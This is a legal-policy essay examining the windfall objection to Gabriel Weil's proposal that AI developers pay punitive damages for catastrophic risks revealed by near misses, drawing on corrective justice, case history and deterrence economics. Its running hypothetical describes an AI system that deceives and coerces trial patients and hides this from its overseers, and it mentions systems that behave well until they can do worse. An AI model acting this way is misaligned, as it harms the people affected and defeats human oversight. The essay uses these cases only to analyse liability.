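# The windfall objection to paying one plaintiff for AI risks imposed on everyone

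## The proposal to charge AI developers for catastrophes that did not happen

The windfall objection is a criticism of court awards that give plaintiffs more than they are owed for the wrong done to them. Critics usually raise it against punitive damages, which courts sometimes add to an award to punish or deter the defendant. These critics may well agree that the defendant should pay, but they object to the money going to someone with no better claim to it than anybody else.

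In 2024 Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts charge AI developers for catastrophes that their systems risked but did not cause. Courts would impose the charge in a lawsuit over some smaller injury, and under ordinary rules the injured person would keep the whole award. That person could collect billions of dollars for a risk imposed on everyone, a far larger windfall than the objection had previously addressed.

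### Tort law and its two kinds of damages

Tort law deals with civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, such as hitting a pedestrian with a car, punching a stranger, keying someone's car, committing medical malpractice, or selling a defective product that injures someone. An injured person who sues and wins usually receives compensatory damages, which is money to make up for the loss. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that, in theory, this sum should leave the plaintiff indifferent between being injured and compensated and never being injured at all. Punitive damages are paid on top of compensatory damages.

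Compensation also affects the behavior of people who have not yet hurt anyone. A company that builds a risky product has little financial reason to consider harm to strangers, which economists call an externality. If the company knows it will have to pay for that harm, it should take about as much care as the risk deserves. Weil is interested in tort law almost entirely because of this second effect.

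In most cases the plaintiff has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Courts apply that test narrowly. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Weil expects courts to apply the test just as narrowly in AI cases. They would ask whether the developer skipped some established precaution, but not whether it should have released a poorly understood system at all. He therefore wants courts to apply strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm however careful it was. The law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and to keeping a tiger.

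Strict liability would make it easier to recover damages for harm that a defendant can afford to pay for, but it would not help with larger harms.

### Harms too large to pay for

Nobody can sue after human extinction or a disaster that shuts the courts. Weil's argument also applies to less extreme disasters. If an AI system killed a million people, the courts would still work and many plaintiffs could sue, but the developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid them. A company with $50 billion in assets and insurance loses the same $50 billion whether it causes $60 billion of damage or $60 trillion, so the threat of compensatory damages gives it no reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

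An uninsurable risk is a risk of harm so large that no defendant or insurer could pay for it afterwards. The threshold for this is unsettled. Weil told AXRP that liability policies cover at most around 10 billion dollars, though his draft had used a threshold of a trillion. American regulators value a statistical life at about 10 million dollars in cost-benefit analysis, so a 10-billion-dollar policy would cover roughly a thousand deaths. Weil would start with a low threshold and let a developer raise it by showing that it can buy more cover. Compensatory damages would apply to harms below the threshold.

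For harms above that threshold, Weil gives an example of how far a company's interests can differ from everyone else's. Suppose a developer has a 50 per cent chance of making 100 billion dollars from a system and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world with it. The developer's owners would die too, but their loss is a tiny part of the whole. The gamble therefore looks good to them, though Weil argues that it is bad for the world.

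### The near-miss charge

Weil proposes collecting the money before a catastrophe, when a smaller harm occurs. He describes a drug company that has an AI system run a clinical trial. The drug is risky, and the system has trouble finding volunteers honestly. It deceives some patients into taking part and coerces others, without reporting the difficulty to the people overseeing it. Several of the patients suffer bad side effects, and they sue.

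The system was misaligned, meaning that it pursued its task in ways that neither the developer nor the drug company intended. The fault happened to show while people could still withdraw or retrain the system. A system that better understood its own situation might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse. When the developer released this one, it could not have been confident which kind it had built. The trial was therefore a near miss, an incident that did limited harm but revealed a risk of far greater harm. Weil would have the court award the patients compensatory damages for their side effects and punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked.

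The size of the addition follows from its purpose. Developers should expect to pay, in total, about as much as the harm they expect to cause. If releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the punitive damages across all the related lawsuits should come to a millionth of the value of human extinction. In Weil (2024), *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a formula divides that total among the plaintiffs:

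S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the total expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct: the probability of each such catastrophe multiplied by its cost, all added together.
- CP is that plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm, across all victims, for which a court could in practice order compensation.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, which measures how far precautions against the injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
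- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

The first fraction gives each plaintiff a share of N in proportion to their loss. The second adjusts that share to give more money for the injuries most closely tied to the catastrophe. A patient the system deliberately deceived would have a higher EP than one harmed by a trivial software error, because work to prevent such deception would probably also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

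A developer that prevents small injuries without reducing the catastrophic risk does not reduce N. It pays less in compensatory damages but still owes the full punitive sum, unless it prevents every compensable injury, in which case there is no plaintiff to sue. Weil acknowledged this danger in reply to a reader of Weil (2024), *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He agreed that liability could push companies to eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophe, and said that the elasticity terms should carry heavy weight for this reason. As he has written the formula, though, those terms cannot fully prevent this. EP is divided by EA, an average of the same quantity, so the terms change each plaintiff's share but leave the total at N. With a single plaintiff, EP and EA are equal and cancel out, however weak the link between the injury and the catastrophe.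 The court would have to exclude weakly related injuries before applying the formula.

Estimating N is the hardest part. Weil would have experts test the system for particular routes to disaster, estimating first whether it is capable of following each route and then how likely it would be to do so. The sum over those routes would be a lower bound, since the experts would miss some. The jury would then choose a figure within the range that a reasonable person could have reached at the time of training or release, with the information that the developer had or should have had. The jury should not raise its estimate because the injury later happened, although Weil allows that the way a system failed can be evidence of what its developer ought to have known. He accepts that juries may make large errors in individual cases, as long as the errors do not lean consistently to one side, because developers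 respond to the payment they expect.

Another problem is that the developer will often have the best evidence about N. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the prospect of tort liability discourages AI companies from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A charge that grows with the risk a company knew about would seem to discourage them further, though a company that chose not to investigate would still owe for what it should have known.

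Before Weil, the economist Robin Hanson suggested punitive damages for AI accidents that resemble the start of a runaway self-improving system, or "foom". To limit the discretion of judges and juries, he used a checklist of worrying features and a fixed formula that raised the penalty steeply with each feature present. Weil objects that many of the features are matters of degree, and that a checklist that weights them equally tracks the actual risk only loosely.

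### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Take the one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and value the 8 billion people now alive at 10 million dollars each. Extinction then costs 80 quadrillion dollars, and a millionth of that is 80 billion, so N is 80 billion dollars. (This counts nothing for future generations. It also uses the regulators' value of a life, which is somewhat higher than the sums in tort judgments.)

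Suppose the clinical trial injures a hundred patients, each loses 200,000 dollars, and all their injuries have the same elasticity. Their losses total 20 million dollars. Each patient bears a hundredth of that loss and so receives a hundredth of N, or 800 million dollars, which is 4,000 times the patient's own loss. If the system had injured only one patient before someone stopped it, that patient would receive all 80 billion dollars.

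| Patients injured | Total compensatory damages | Punitive damages for each patient | Multiple of each patient's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $80 billion | 400,000 |
| 10 | $2 million | $8 billion | 40,000 |
| 100 | $20 million | $800 million | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | $2 billion | $8 million | 40 |

The fewer people the near miss injures, the more each of them collects, even though each patient's own injury is the same in every row. Unequal elasticities would change how the total is divided but not the total itself. If fifty of the hundred patients had an elasticity of 1 and the other fifty 0.2, the first group would receive about 1.33 billion dollars each and the second about 267 million each.

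Very little of this money reflects danger to the person who receives it. Each patient, like each of the other 8 billion people alive, faced a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an extinction, which comes to ten dollars if a life is valued at 10 million dollars. The rest of the 80 billion dollars is the risk component, the part of an award measured by danger to people other than the plaintiff.

The table takes CT to be the harm the system actually did, which is how Weil suggests courts estimate it. But his definition refers to expected harm, which can be much higher or lower. If a developer should have expected a hundred injuries and by luck there was only one, the definition gives the one injured patient 800 million dollars instead of 80 billion. The definition can also raise awards. Suppose the system had a one-in-ten chance of injuring a hundred patients and otherwise would injure nobody.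 Expected compensable harm is then 2 million dollars, and if the injuries occur, each patient receives 8 billion, for a total of 800 billion.

Weil's purpose requires that total, absurd as it looks. A one-in-ten chance of paying 800 billion dollars is an expected cost of 80 billion, which matches the risk. If the court awarded only 80 billion, the developer's expected cost would be 8 billion for an 80-billion-dollar risk. So for the scheme to give developers the right incentives, plaintiffs must receive more money as near misses become less likely.

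The charge would deter the gambler in Weil's example, as Weil intends. A 50 per cent chance of 100 billion dollars is worth 50 billion, so a developer that expected to pay 80 billion for taking that chance would wait until it could make the system safer.

The developer must also be able to pay the punitive award, which limits the size of the harms the scheme can cover. According to Weil, this limit depends on how often near misses occur. If there are a thousand near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to a thousand times the maximum insurable sum. With insurance capped at 10 billion dollars, near misses would have to outnumber extinctions by eight million to one for awards within the cap to cover the full 80 quadrillion dollars. Weil accepts that liability works poorly against catastrophes that arrive without warning, and says that advance approval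 might be necessary if near misses are rare.

### Where the proposal stands

American courts could not award these sums under present law. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, so courts cannot award them for ordinary negligence or strict liability. The developer in the clinical-trial case may have been neither malicious nor reckless, and Weil's scheme would drop the requirement. He also concedes, in his summary of the draft, that there is no precedent for measuring punitive damages by injuries that never occurred. Courts that use punitive damages for deterrence typically do so when the defendant has already harmed many people, most of whom will never win a lawsuit. Constitutional limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages are another obstacle.

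Weil thinks that judges have the power to make both changes but that legislatures are more likely to. A court could not easily abolish the malice requirement for AI developers without abolishing it for other defendants too. A legislature could also announce the charge before the first near miss, whereas courts must wait for a case, and developers might make the important decisions about training and release before that case is decided. His draft also includes measures that only a legislature could adopt, such as compulsory liability insurance and an AI safety fund that would receive part of the punitive damages.

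The draft is now titled "Closing the AI Accountability Gap: Strict Liability and Punitive Damages for Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and Ramakrishnan cites it as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. The central idea is the same. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of Weil's February 2026 talk at Harvard, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), still listed punitive damages for uninsurable risks as part of his framework.

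No court or legislature appears to have adopted the near-miss charge. Weil has helped draft state bills in Rhode Island and New York, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, another podcast interview, but that work concerns the strict-liability half of his programme. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) would make a developer liable, regardless of care, when its system injures someone through conduct that would be negligent, tortious or criminal in a human adult, unless a user or intermediary intended the conduct or negligently caused it. The deceived patients might well recover for their side effects under such a law. The bill does not address punitive damages or harm that did not happen. BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) records no action on the bill after it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day.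 FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) shows that a Senate committee had recommended holding an earlier bill for further study.

*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, takes almost the opposite approach to Weil's. It proposes strict liability for catastrophes that actually occur, such as a hundred deaths, serious injury to five hundred people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage. The clinical trial would fall far below those thresholds, so the bill would give the patients no new rights. For a million deaths, it would make the developer liable but would not ensure that the developer could pay. Weil had raised this objection in 2024, when the AI company Anthropic urged California lawmakers to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes.

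Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts had drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also described the draft as helping people whom AI systems have harmed. A week later, Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and predicted conflict over who would pay. Courts have begun to hear the first substantial group of tort suits over the general-purpose models behind modern chatbots. In one of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida ruled on motions to dismiss in 2025.

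## The objection that damages should repair only the wrong done to the plaintiff

Each of the hundred patients in the worked example would collect 800 million dollars in punitive damages, but only about ten dollars of it reflects danger to that patient. The usual argument against paying patients the remainder is based on corrective justice, the view that private law repairs a wrong between the person who did it and the person who suffered it.

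### Corrective justice

Aristotle distinguished two kinds of justice in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Distributive justice concerns how to divide something, such as money or public office, among any number of people by some criterion, such as merit. Corrective justice concerns only two people, one of whom has wronged the other. Aristotle pictured them as starting out equal. If each has 10 and one takes 3 from the other, they are left with 13 and 7. The judge makes the taker return the 3, whichever of them is the better person. If the judge made the taker hand over 5, they would end with 8 and 12, which is also unequal.

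This fits theft better than accidents, since a driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg gains nothing to hand back. Ernest Weinrib, a law professor at the University of Toronto, instead describes the relation between driver and pedestrian in terms of rights. The driver has a duty of care because the pedestrian has a right not to be injured. Weinrib (2001), in *Correlativity, Personality, and the Emerging Consensus on Corrective Justice*, calls this link between right and duty correlativity. He argues that the plaintiff must therefore win for the same reason the defendant loses, so a judge should ignore facts that concern only one of them, such as the driver's wealth or the pedestrian's poverty.

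Weinrib (2003), in *Punishment and Disgorgement as Contract Remedies*, argues that the plaintiff's right continues after the injury as a claim to have the injury undone, so the defendant must restore what the plaintiff lost, or its value, and no more. On this view, a judge may not add a sum to deter other defendants, even if deterrence is a worthy aim, because deterring others is no reason to pay this plaintiff. Punishment doesn't justify the extra sum either, because it depends only on what the defendant deserves. Weinrib concludes that punitive damages are a windfall.

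Jules Coleman, a philosopher of law, started further from this view. In his early work he based the defendant's liability on a wrongful gain and the plaintiff's recovery on a wrongful loss, so somebody other than the wrongdoer could in principle pay the plaintiff. By *Risks and Wrongs* (1992) he held that wrongdoers have a duty to repair the wrongful losses they are responsible for, and he later accepted correlativity. He still puts more weight on loss than Weinrib, who thinks that someone can violate a right without leaving its holder worse off, as when a trespasser crosses a field and does no damage.

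The philosopher Arthur Ripstein accepted correlativity from the start but rejected the Kantian and Hegelian idea of the person that Weinrib attaches to it. His earlier work begins from fair terms of interaction and holds that people who expose others to more risk than those terms allow must treat the resulting losses as their own. The three theories differ on what a defendant must repair, but under all of them the patient in the clinical trial has a claim to 200,000 dollars for the side effects, and none gives a reason for the 800 million.

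### The argument in steps

The objection can be set out as follows:

1. A plaintiff has a right to damages only so far as they repair a wrong that the defendant did to that plaintiff.
2. The risk component corresponds to danger to people other than the plaintiff.
3. Endangering other people does not wrong the plaintiff.
4. So the plaintiff has no right to the risk component.
5. A court should not make one person pay another money to which the recipient has no right, unless there is some other good reason for that recipient to have it.
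6. So a court should not award the risk component to the plaintiff, unless there is some other good reason for the plaintiff to have it.

*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a 1928 New York case that Weinrib treats as the leading example, supports the third step. Railroad guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales fell on Helen Palsgraf, standing well down the platform. The court ruled against her because, although the guards may have been careless towards the man with the package, she could not base a claim on a wrong to somebody else. Palsgraf had at least been injured by the carelessness she complained of, whereas the patients in the clinical trial would be collecting damages for an extinction that injured nobody.

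One reply to the third step is that conduct which endangers the whole world also treats the plaintiff with special contempt. This is partly right. Courts have long awarded aggravated damages when a defendant's malice adds to the injury, and Weinrib accepts them because an insult to the plaintiff's dignity is part of what the plaintiff suffered. But the size of the insult depends on how the defendant treated the plaintiff and, unlike the risk component, does not grow in proportion to the number of strangers in danger.

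Weinrib would drop the exception in the fifth step, since he thinks private law should not serve social goals at all. The argument is more persuasive with the exception, because someone who cares mainly about deterrence can then accept every step and must still explain why the money should go to the plaintiff. In *Restitutionary Damages as Corrective Justice*, an article about making wrongdoers give up their profits, Weinrib (2000) describes the two ways to answer. A defender of such an award can justify it despite the windfall, or can show that it is not a windfall because the plaintiff has a right to it. The first answer relies on the exception. The second has to reject one of the first three steps, as some defenders of civil recourse do when they argue that the wronged person's right to act against the wrongdoer includes a right to punitive damages.

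### Three complaints about the same payment

People who call an award a windfall may be making any of three complaints, and a change that addresses one may not address the others.

One complaint is that the plaintiff has no claim to the risk component. This is the complaint in the numbered argument, and it would hold even if everyone else in danger had already been fully paid from another source. Giving the money to anyone else, or even destroying it, would resolve the complaint.

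A different complaint is that the other people in danger get nothing. The court would calculate the 80 billion dollars from the danger to 8 billion people but pay it to only a hundred of them. Neither burning the money nor paying it into a treasury that spent it on something unrelated would help the rest. Partly in response to this kind of problem, the law professor Catherine Sharkey proposed societal damages, which compensate for harm to people other than the plaintiff.

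The third complaint is that the payment depends on luck. Suppose the system deceives two patients in the same way and both take the same drug, but only one has side effects. That patient collects 800 million dollars, while the other collects little or nothing, because the formula multiplies the risk component by the patient's own share of the compensable loss. Luck matters in ordinary tort law too. If a speeding driver hits one pedestrian and misses another, only the first can recover for a broken leg. But in that case the difference in payment matches the difference in loss, whereas here a difference of 200,000 dollars in loss produces a difference of more than 800 million dollars in payment, although both patients faced the same risk of extinction.

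Weinrib's theory cannot support the complaint about luck, because that complaint compares one endangered person with another. He assigns such comparisons to distributive justice, which he says has no place in deciding whether a defendant is liable. A critic who thinks it unfair to treat the two patients unequally therefore needs a principle of equal treatment as well as corrective justice. Dividing the 80 billion dollars equally among everyone alive would answer all three complaints, but each person would receive ten dollars, and each payment might cost more than that to deliver.

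### Judges and reformers before AI

American judges were making similar complaints in the nineteenth century. One was that a civil jury could punish a public wrong with any sum it liked, while a criminal court punishing the same wrong had to keep its sentence within limits set by the legislature. Martin (2003), in *Dardinger v. Anthem Blue Cross & Blue Shield*, traces this complaint to *Pike v. Dilling*, an 1861 Maine case. In *Fay v. Parker*, decided in the early 1870s, the New Hampshire court called punitive damages a "monstrous heresy" and asked how punishing a defendant could be a civil remedy for a plaintiff.

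Those two cases were mainly about whether a civil court should punish anyone. In *Bass v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1877), the Wisconsin court asked why someone who had been fully compensated should recover anything more. It also asked why, if the court is punishing the defendant, the money should go to that person instead of "the public in whose behalf he is punished." *The Split Award Statute* (Sloane, 1993) quotes both questions. The Illinois court repeated the point in *Eshelman v. Rawalt* (1921), observing that an individual was appropriating damages for an offense against the social order, but it concluded only that courts should watch such awards carefully. In a 1983 dissent in *Smith v. Wade*, Supreme Court Justice William Rehnquist wrote that even if a civil trial was the right place to impose such a penalty, the state should receive it.

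English courts restricted punitive damages, which they call exemplary damages, much more severely. In *Rookes v. Barnard* (1964) Lord Devlin confined them to oppressive acts by government servants, wrongs from which the defendant expected to make more than any compensation would cost, and cases where a statute allowed them. He also required the plaintiff to be "the victim of the punishable behaviour", a rule that the House of Lords, then the highest British court, restated in *Kuddus v Chief Constable of Leicestershire Constabulary* (2001). That rule would stop anyone who was not a victim from collecting, but it would not by itself limit a deceived patient's award to the part of the punishable behavior that affected that patient.

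The best-known statement of the windfall objection comes from a libel case, *Cassell & Co Ltd v Broome (No 1)* (1972). A book by David Irving blamed a retired naval captain, Jack Broome, for much of the destruction of an Allied convoy in the Second World War. The jury awarded Broome 15,000 pounds in compensation and another 25,000 in punitive damages. The publisher appealed, and the House of Lords let the award stand, but Lord Reid attacked the principle behind the punitive damages. He accepted that when a defendant had behaved outrageously, a jury could choose the highest sum that might fairly count as compensation, because money cannot measure an injury to reputation exactly. He called anything above that "a pure and undeserved windfall" for the plaintiff and thought "fine" was an accurate word for it.

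Lord Reid also objected on behalf of defendants that the law did not properly define the offense, set no maximum penalty, left the sentence to an inexperienced jury and gave the defendant no effective appeal. He thought only Parliament could abolish punitive damages altogether, so he upheld them, but only where earlier cases had firmly established them. Paying punitive damages to the Treasury would end the windfall, but the defendant would still have none of the protections of a criminal trial.

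The Law Commission, the official body that proposes legal reforms for England and Wales, took the opposite view in 1997. It recommended making punitive damages more widely available and letting plaintiffs keep them. If one act had several victims, only the first to win punitive damages would receive any, so that the defendant would not pay them twice. In a near miss, this rule could give one quick litigant the full 80 billion dollars and the other 99 patients only their compensation.

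Jaffey, in *The Law Commission Report on Aggravated, Exemplary and Restitutionary Damages*, thought that failing to punish someone who deserved it was worse than giving a plaintiff a windfall. That seems a fair reply to anyone who would abolish punitive damages solely because of the windfall. But he expected the rule for multiple victims to make the law look capricious. The law firm CMS, in *Where the Law Commission is wrong on punitive damages*, called the rule's practical effects "potentially appalling". According to Hansard (1999), the government accepted the commission's recommendations on two other kinds of damages but did not adopt its proposals on punitive damages.

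According to Sharkey's *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003), many American judges had by the start of this century come to regard the windfall as a tolerable side effect of punishing and deterring wrongdoers. She thought the problem was growing, because juries were increasingly using one person's lawsuit to charge a company for what it had done to customers across a state or the country. Such awards resembled the result of a class action, in which one case settles the claims of a large group. But the defendant lacked a class action's protections, and one plaintiff kept the money that a class would have shared.

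Sharkey was mainly concerned with companies that had injured people besides the plaintiff. Those people had lost something, and it was easy to see what they might claim. Everyone outside the clinical trial, by contrast, is exactly as well off as before.

### Whether a risk that comes to nothing wrongs anyone

American negligence law generally gives no claim to someone who has only been put at risk. In *Unrealized Torts*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2002) examine lawsuits by people whom a defendant had put at greater risk of an illness or injury that had not yet appeared. They deny that there are incomplete torts comparable to the crime of attempted murder, though some lawyers saw these suits as the beginning of such a class. They also deny that the extra risk is itself the harm for which the plaintiff can sue. A plaintiff must show a completed wrong, which in negligence normally requires an injury.

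They point out that this rule is hard to explain if tort law exists to deter. A company that exposes a thousand people to a toxin has behaved just as badly whether or not any of them falls ill, and a court that wanted to discourage exposure could charge for it immediately. The rule makes more sense if tort law exists to let people respond to wrongs they have suffered, which is the civil-recourse view. Weinrib reaches a similar result by treating negligence as a sequence that begins when the defendant creates an unreasonable risk and ends when the risk turns into injury to the plaintiff. In the clinical trial, that sequence was completed for the patients' side effects but not for extinction, even with respect to the patients.

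*Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2023) collects statements by courts and scholars that harm is a general requirement of tort law. But a rule about when people may sue does not settle whether they have been wronged. Legislatures and courts may have practical reasons to turn away billions of tiny claims, even if the claims are sound. And if Weinrib is right about the harmless trespasser, a person can be wronged without suffering a loss.

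Philosophers disagree about whether exposing someone to a risk wrongs her if the injury never happens. In a common example, a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins it, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. Most people feel that he has wronged her, though nothing in her life has changed. Claire Finkelstein, in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003), argued that exposure to risk is itself a harm because people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risk as well as injury. John Oberdiek, in "Towards a Right Against Risking" (2009), argued that the wrong lies in a loss of autonomy. A hidden trap in a field takes away a safe path even if the walker steps around it. On this account, a developer that risks extinction commits an unusually serious wrong because it leaves nobody with a safe path.

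Stephen Perry, a legal philosopher (and not the Perry of *Negligence Without Harm*), has argued against treating risk as harm. One difficulty is that a risk depends on the information used to describe it. The sleeping stranger faced a one-in-six chance of death given what the man knew, but no chance given where the bullet was. This difficulty is acute for the near-miss charge. If the system in the clinical trial was always going to show its faults early, the one-in-a-million probability of extinction may reflect the developer's ignorance more than any danger to a farmer in Peru. The developer still behaved badly, but the farmer's complaint against it is weaker.

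Another difficulty is that everyone imposes small risks on everyone else. Each car journey slightly endangers every pedestrian along the route. If every such risk were a wrong, hardly anyone could leave the house without wronging people. Counting only unreasonable risks as wrongs would avoid this result, and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, taken for private profit, would still seem to be a wrong. But Weil's scheme includes strict liability, which would also make a developer pay for catastrophic risks that it had taken reasonable care to avoid. It is much less clear that imposing those risks wrongs anybody.

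The argument that a developer has wronged people seems strongest when it knowingly risks their lives and weakest when it makes a reasonable mistake about a system nobody understands well. The windfall objection does not depend on deciding which of these cases involve a wrong.

### What share belongs to the plaintiff

If exposure to the risk wrongs people, it wrongs all 8 billion of them, and each has a small claim. Measured by expected loss, each claim is worth ten dollars. It may be worth less if a violation of a right without any loss earns only a token sum. In *Carey v. Piphus*, a 1978 case that Sloane cites, the Supreme Court limited such damages to one dollar for pupils whose school had suspended them without a fair procedure. Even at ten dollars each, the hundred patients together have a claim to only 1,000 dollars of the 80 billion, and the rest belongs to the other people exposed.

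A higher value for each claim would not increase the patients' share, because everyone else's claim would rise too. The patients might persuade a court to let them collect on the other claims in their lawsuit, as class representatives do, but they would then have to pass that money on. If the court had counted the value of future generations in N, part of the award would be for people who do not exist yet and may never exist, and the patients would have no better claim to that part than anyone else alive.

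If a risk that comes to nothing wrongs nobody, there are no small claims to add up, and the patients are entitled only to compensation for their side effects. The 80 billion dollars is then a charge for dangerous conduct, much like the fine that Lord Reid described. Nagareda (1998), in *Outrageous Fortune and the Criminalization of Mass Torts*, explains why such a charge fits poorly in a tort case. Tort law requires the defendant to have injured somebody, whereas criminal law can punish bad conduct that caused no harm. He was writing about makers of breast implants and cigarettes, who he thought might have behaved outrageously without causing the illnesses that people sued over, and he wanted political institutions to decide whether to condemn them. The near-miss charge differs because the patients were injured. But their injuries do not include the catastrophe for which the developer would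 pay, so their lawsuit gives the court an opportunity to impose the charge but does not entitle them to the money.

The comparison with a fine is imperfect, because Weil would charge developers that were neither malicious nor reckless. In Weinrib's account, punishment is for people who deliberately coerce or defraud others and so act as if the whole system of rights did not bind them. A careful developer that does not know its system is deceiving patients has not done this. Its payment would be closer to a tax on danger, but the patients have no more right to the proceeds of a tax than to those of a fine.

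The objection also doesn't affect how much the developer should pay. The Wisconsin judges in *Bass* asked why the money went to the plaintiff, and Rehnquist wanted it to go to the state. Weinrib would keep punishment out of private law entirely and leave it to criminal law. A developer needs separate arguments for other objections, such as that nobody should pay for a disaster that did not happen or that a jury cannot estimate the risk. If the developer paid the same 80 billion dollars into a public treasury, the patients would no longer receive money they have no right to.

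## The view that only what the defendant pays matters

In the worked example, the developer pays 80 billion dollars because a smaller charge could leave a dangerous release profitable. That reasoning holds whether the money goes to the patients, the Treasury or nobody. Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law and later a federal judge, wrote in 1972 that payment to the plaintiff is, from an economic standpoint, "a detail". Sharkey notes that he was discussing compensatory damages, but she thinks the same argument would hold for punitive damages. In 1990 the law professor Thomas Galligan applied the argument directly to punitive damages, calling the windfall "irrelevant" purely from the perspective of deterrence.

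People who hold this view reject the first step of the argument from corrective justice. They see damages as a price on harmful conduct, so the size of the wrong done to the plaintiff does not limit what a court may award.

### Harm divided by the chance of liability

Posner thought that ordinary compensation usually makes injurers pay the right amount, and that if they had to pay more, they might give up activities that are worth their risks. On this reasoning, punitive damages need a special justification.

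Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability for the harm it caused. Suppose a company can dump a load of toxic waste at night, doing 100,000 dollars of harm, or dispose of it safely for 60,000 dollars. Only one dumper in four is held liable. If courts award only compensation, dumping costs the company 25,000 dollars on average, so it dumps the waste.

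To correct this, a court can choose total damages D so that the company's average payment equals the harm. If H is the harm and p is the probability of being held liable, then p × D = H, which gives

D = H / p

Here D is 100,000 dollars divided by a quarter, or 400,000 dollars, of which 100,000 is compensation and 300,000 is punitive. Dumping now costs the company 100,000 dollars on average, so the company pays for safe disposal. If safe disposal cost 150,000 dollars, the company would still dump, and the economists would accept that because the precaution would cost more than the harm.

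The rule does not require malice, although Polinsky and Shavell mention a separate reason to take away illicit gains from malicious acts. It also does not depend on the defendant's wealth. The Cato Institute's *Philip Morris v. Williams* summarizes a brief in which the two economists argued that large and small companies generally have enough reason to take precautions when each pays for the harm it causes.

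American courts have been wary of the rule. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, a case about an insurer that had cheated its customers, a Utah trial court found that the company would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. The formula, applied mechanically to the Campbells' 1 million dollars in compensatory damages, would have produced at least 50 billion. The Campbells won 145 million in punitive damages, but the Supreme Court struck down that award in 2003. The Court thought the odds of punishment had little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered. Sharkey (2013) writes in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* that the Court has "all but rejected economic deterrence" in favor of retribution, though states keep some freedom to pursue deterrence.

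### From harm that escapes liability to harm that never happened

Weil's proposal has the same purpose as this rule, but it charges for the chance of a catastrophe. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives a version of the clinical trial with smaller figures. A hundred patients each lose 100,000 dollars, and each would receive 20 million dollars in punitive damages for a 0.2 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

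If all hundred patients are sure to sue and win, Polinsky and Shavell's rule gives them no punitive damages, because the developer already pays for all the harm it caused. If half the injured patients would never discover the deception, the rule doubles the damages of those who do, to 200,000 dollars each. The extra 100,000 dollars in each award corresponds to the injury of a patient who never discovered the deception, whereas the 20 million dollars in Weil's version corresponds to no injury that anyone suffered.

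The formula divides by the probability of being held liable. That probability is zero after human extinction, so the formula gives no usable award for the catastrophe itself, and Weil has to attach the charge to the near miss instead.

This extension seems legitimate to someone interested only in deterrence. A developer deciding whether to release a system compares its expected profits with its expected payments. Injuries that no court will discover and catastrophes that no company could pay for both make those payments lower than the expected harm. Weil describes his approach as consistent with the main reason for punitive damages, that compensation alone deters too little. He also points out that economists of law have long criticized requiring malice or recklessness for punitive damages.

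But the extension makes the calculation much harder. Polinsky and Shavell suggested counting the traffic on a road at night to estimate how often someone would see a midnight dumper. No one can make a similar count for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If a court overestimates how many dumpers escape, someone can in principle find the undetected dumps and correct the estimate. But a court could learn little from the world's survival about whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

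### Why economists might still care who receives the money

Sharkey reports that later economists found a large award to the plaintiff could waste resources by encouraging unnecessary lawsuits and by making potential victims less careful. A lawsuit takes the time of lawyers, experts and judges, and a plaintiff deciding whether to sue has no reason to count the defendant's legal bill or the court's costs. People may therefore bring suits that cost society more than the extra deterrence is worth.

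The effect on victims is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the consequences. Ordinary compensation gives people little reason to want an injury, but an extra 800 million dollars might make them want one. If a volunteer for a trial like the one in the worked example had one chance in a thousand of collecting that sum, volunteering would be worth 800,000 dollars on average, and some people would join hoping the system was dangerous.

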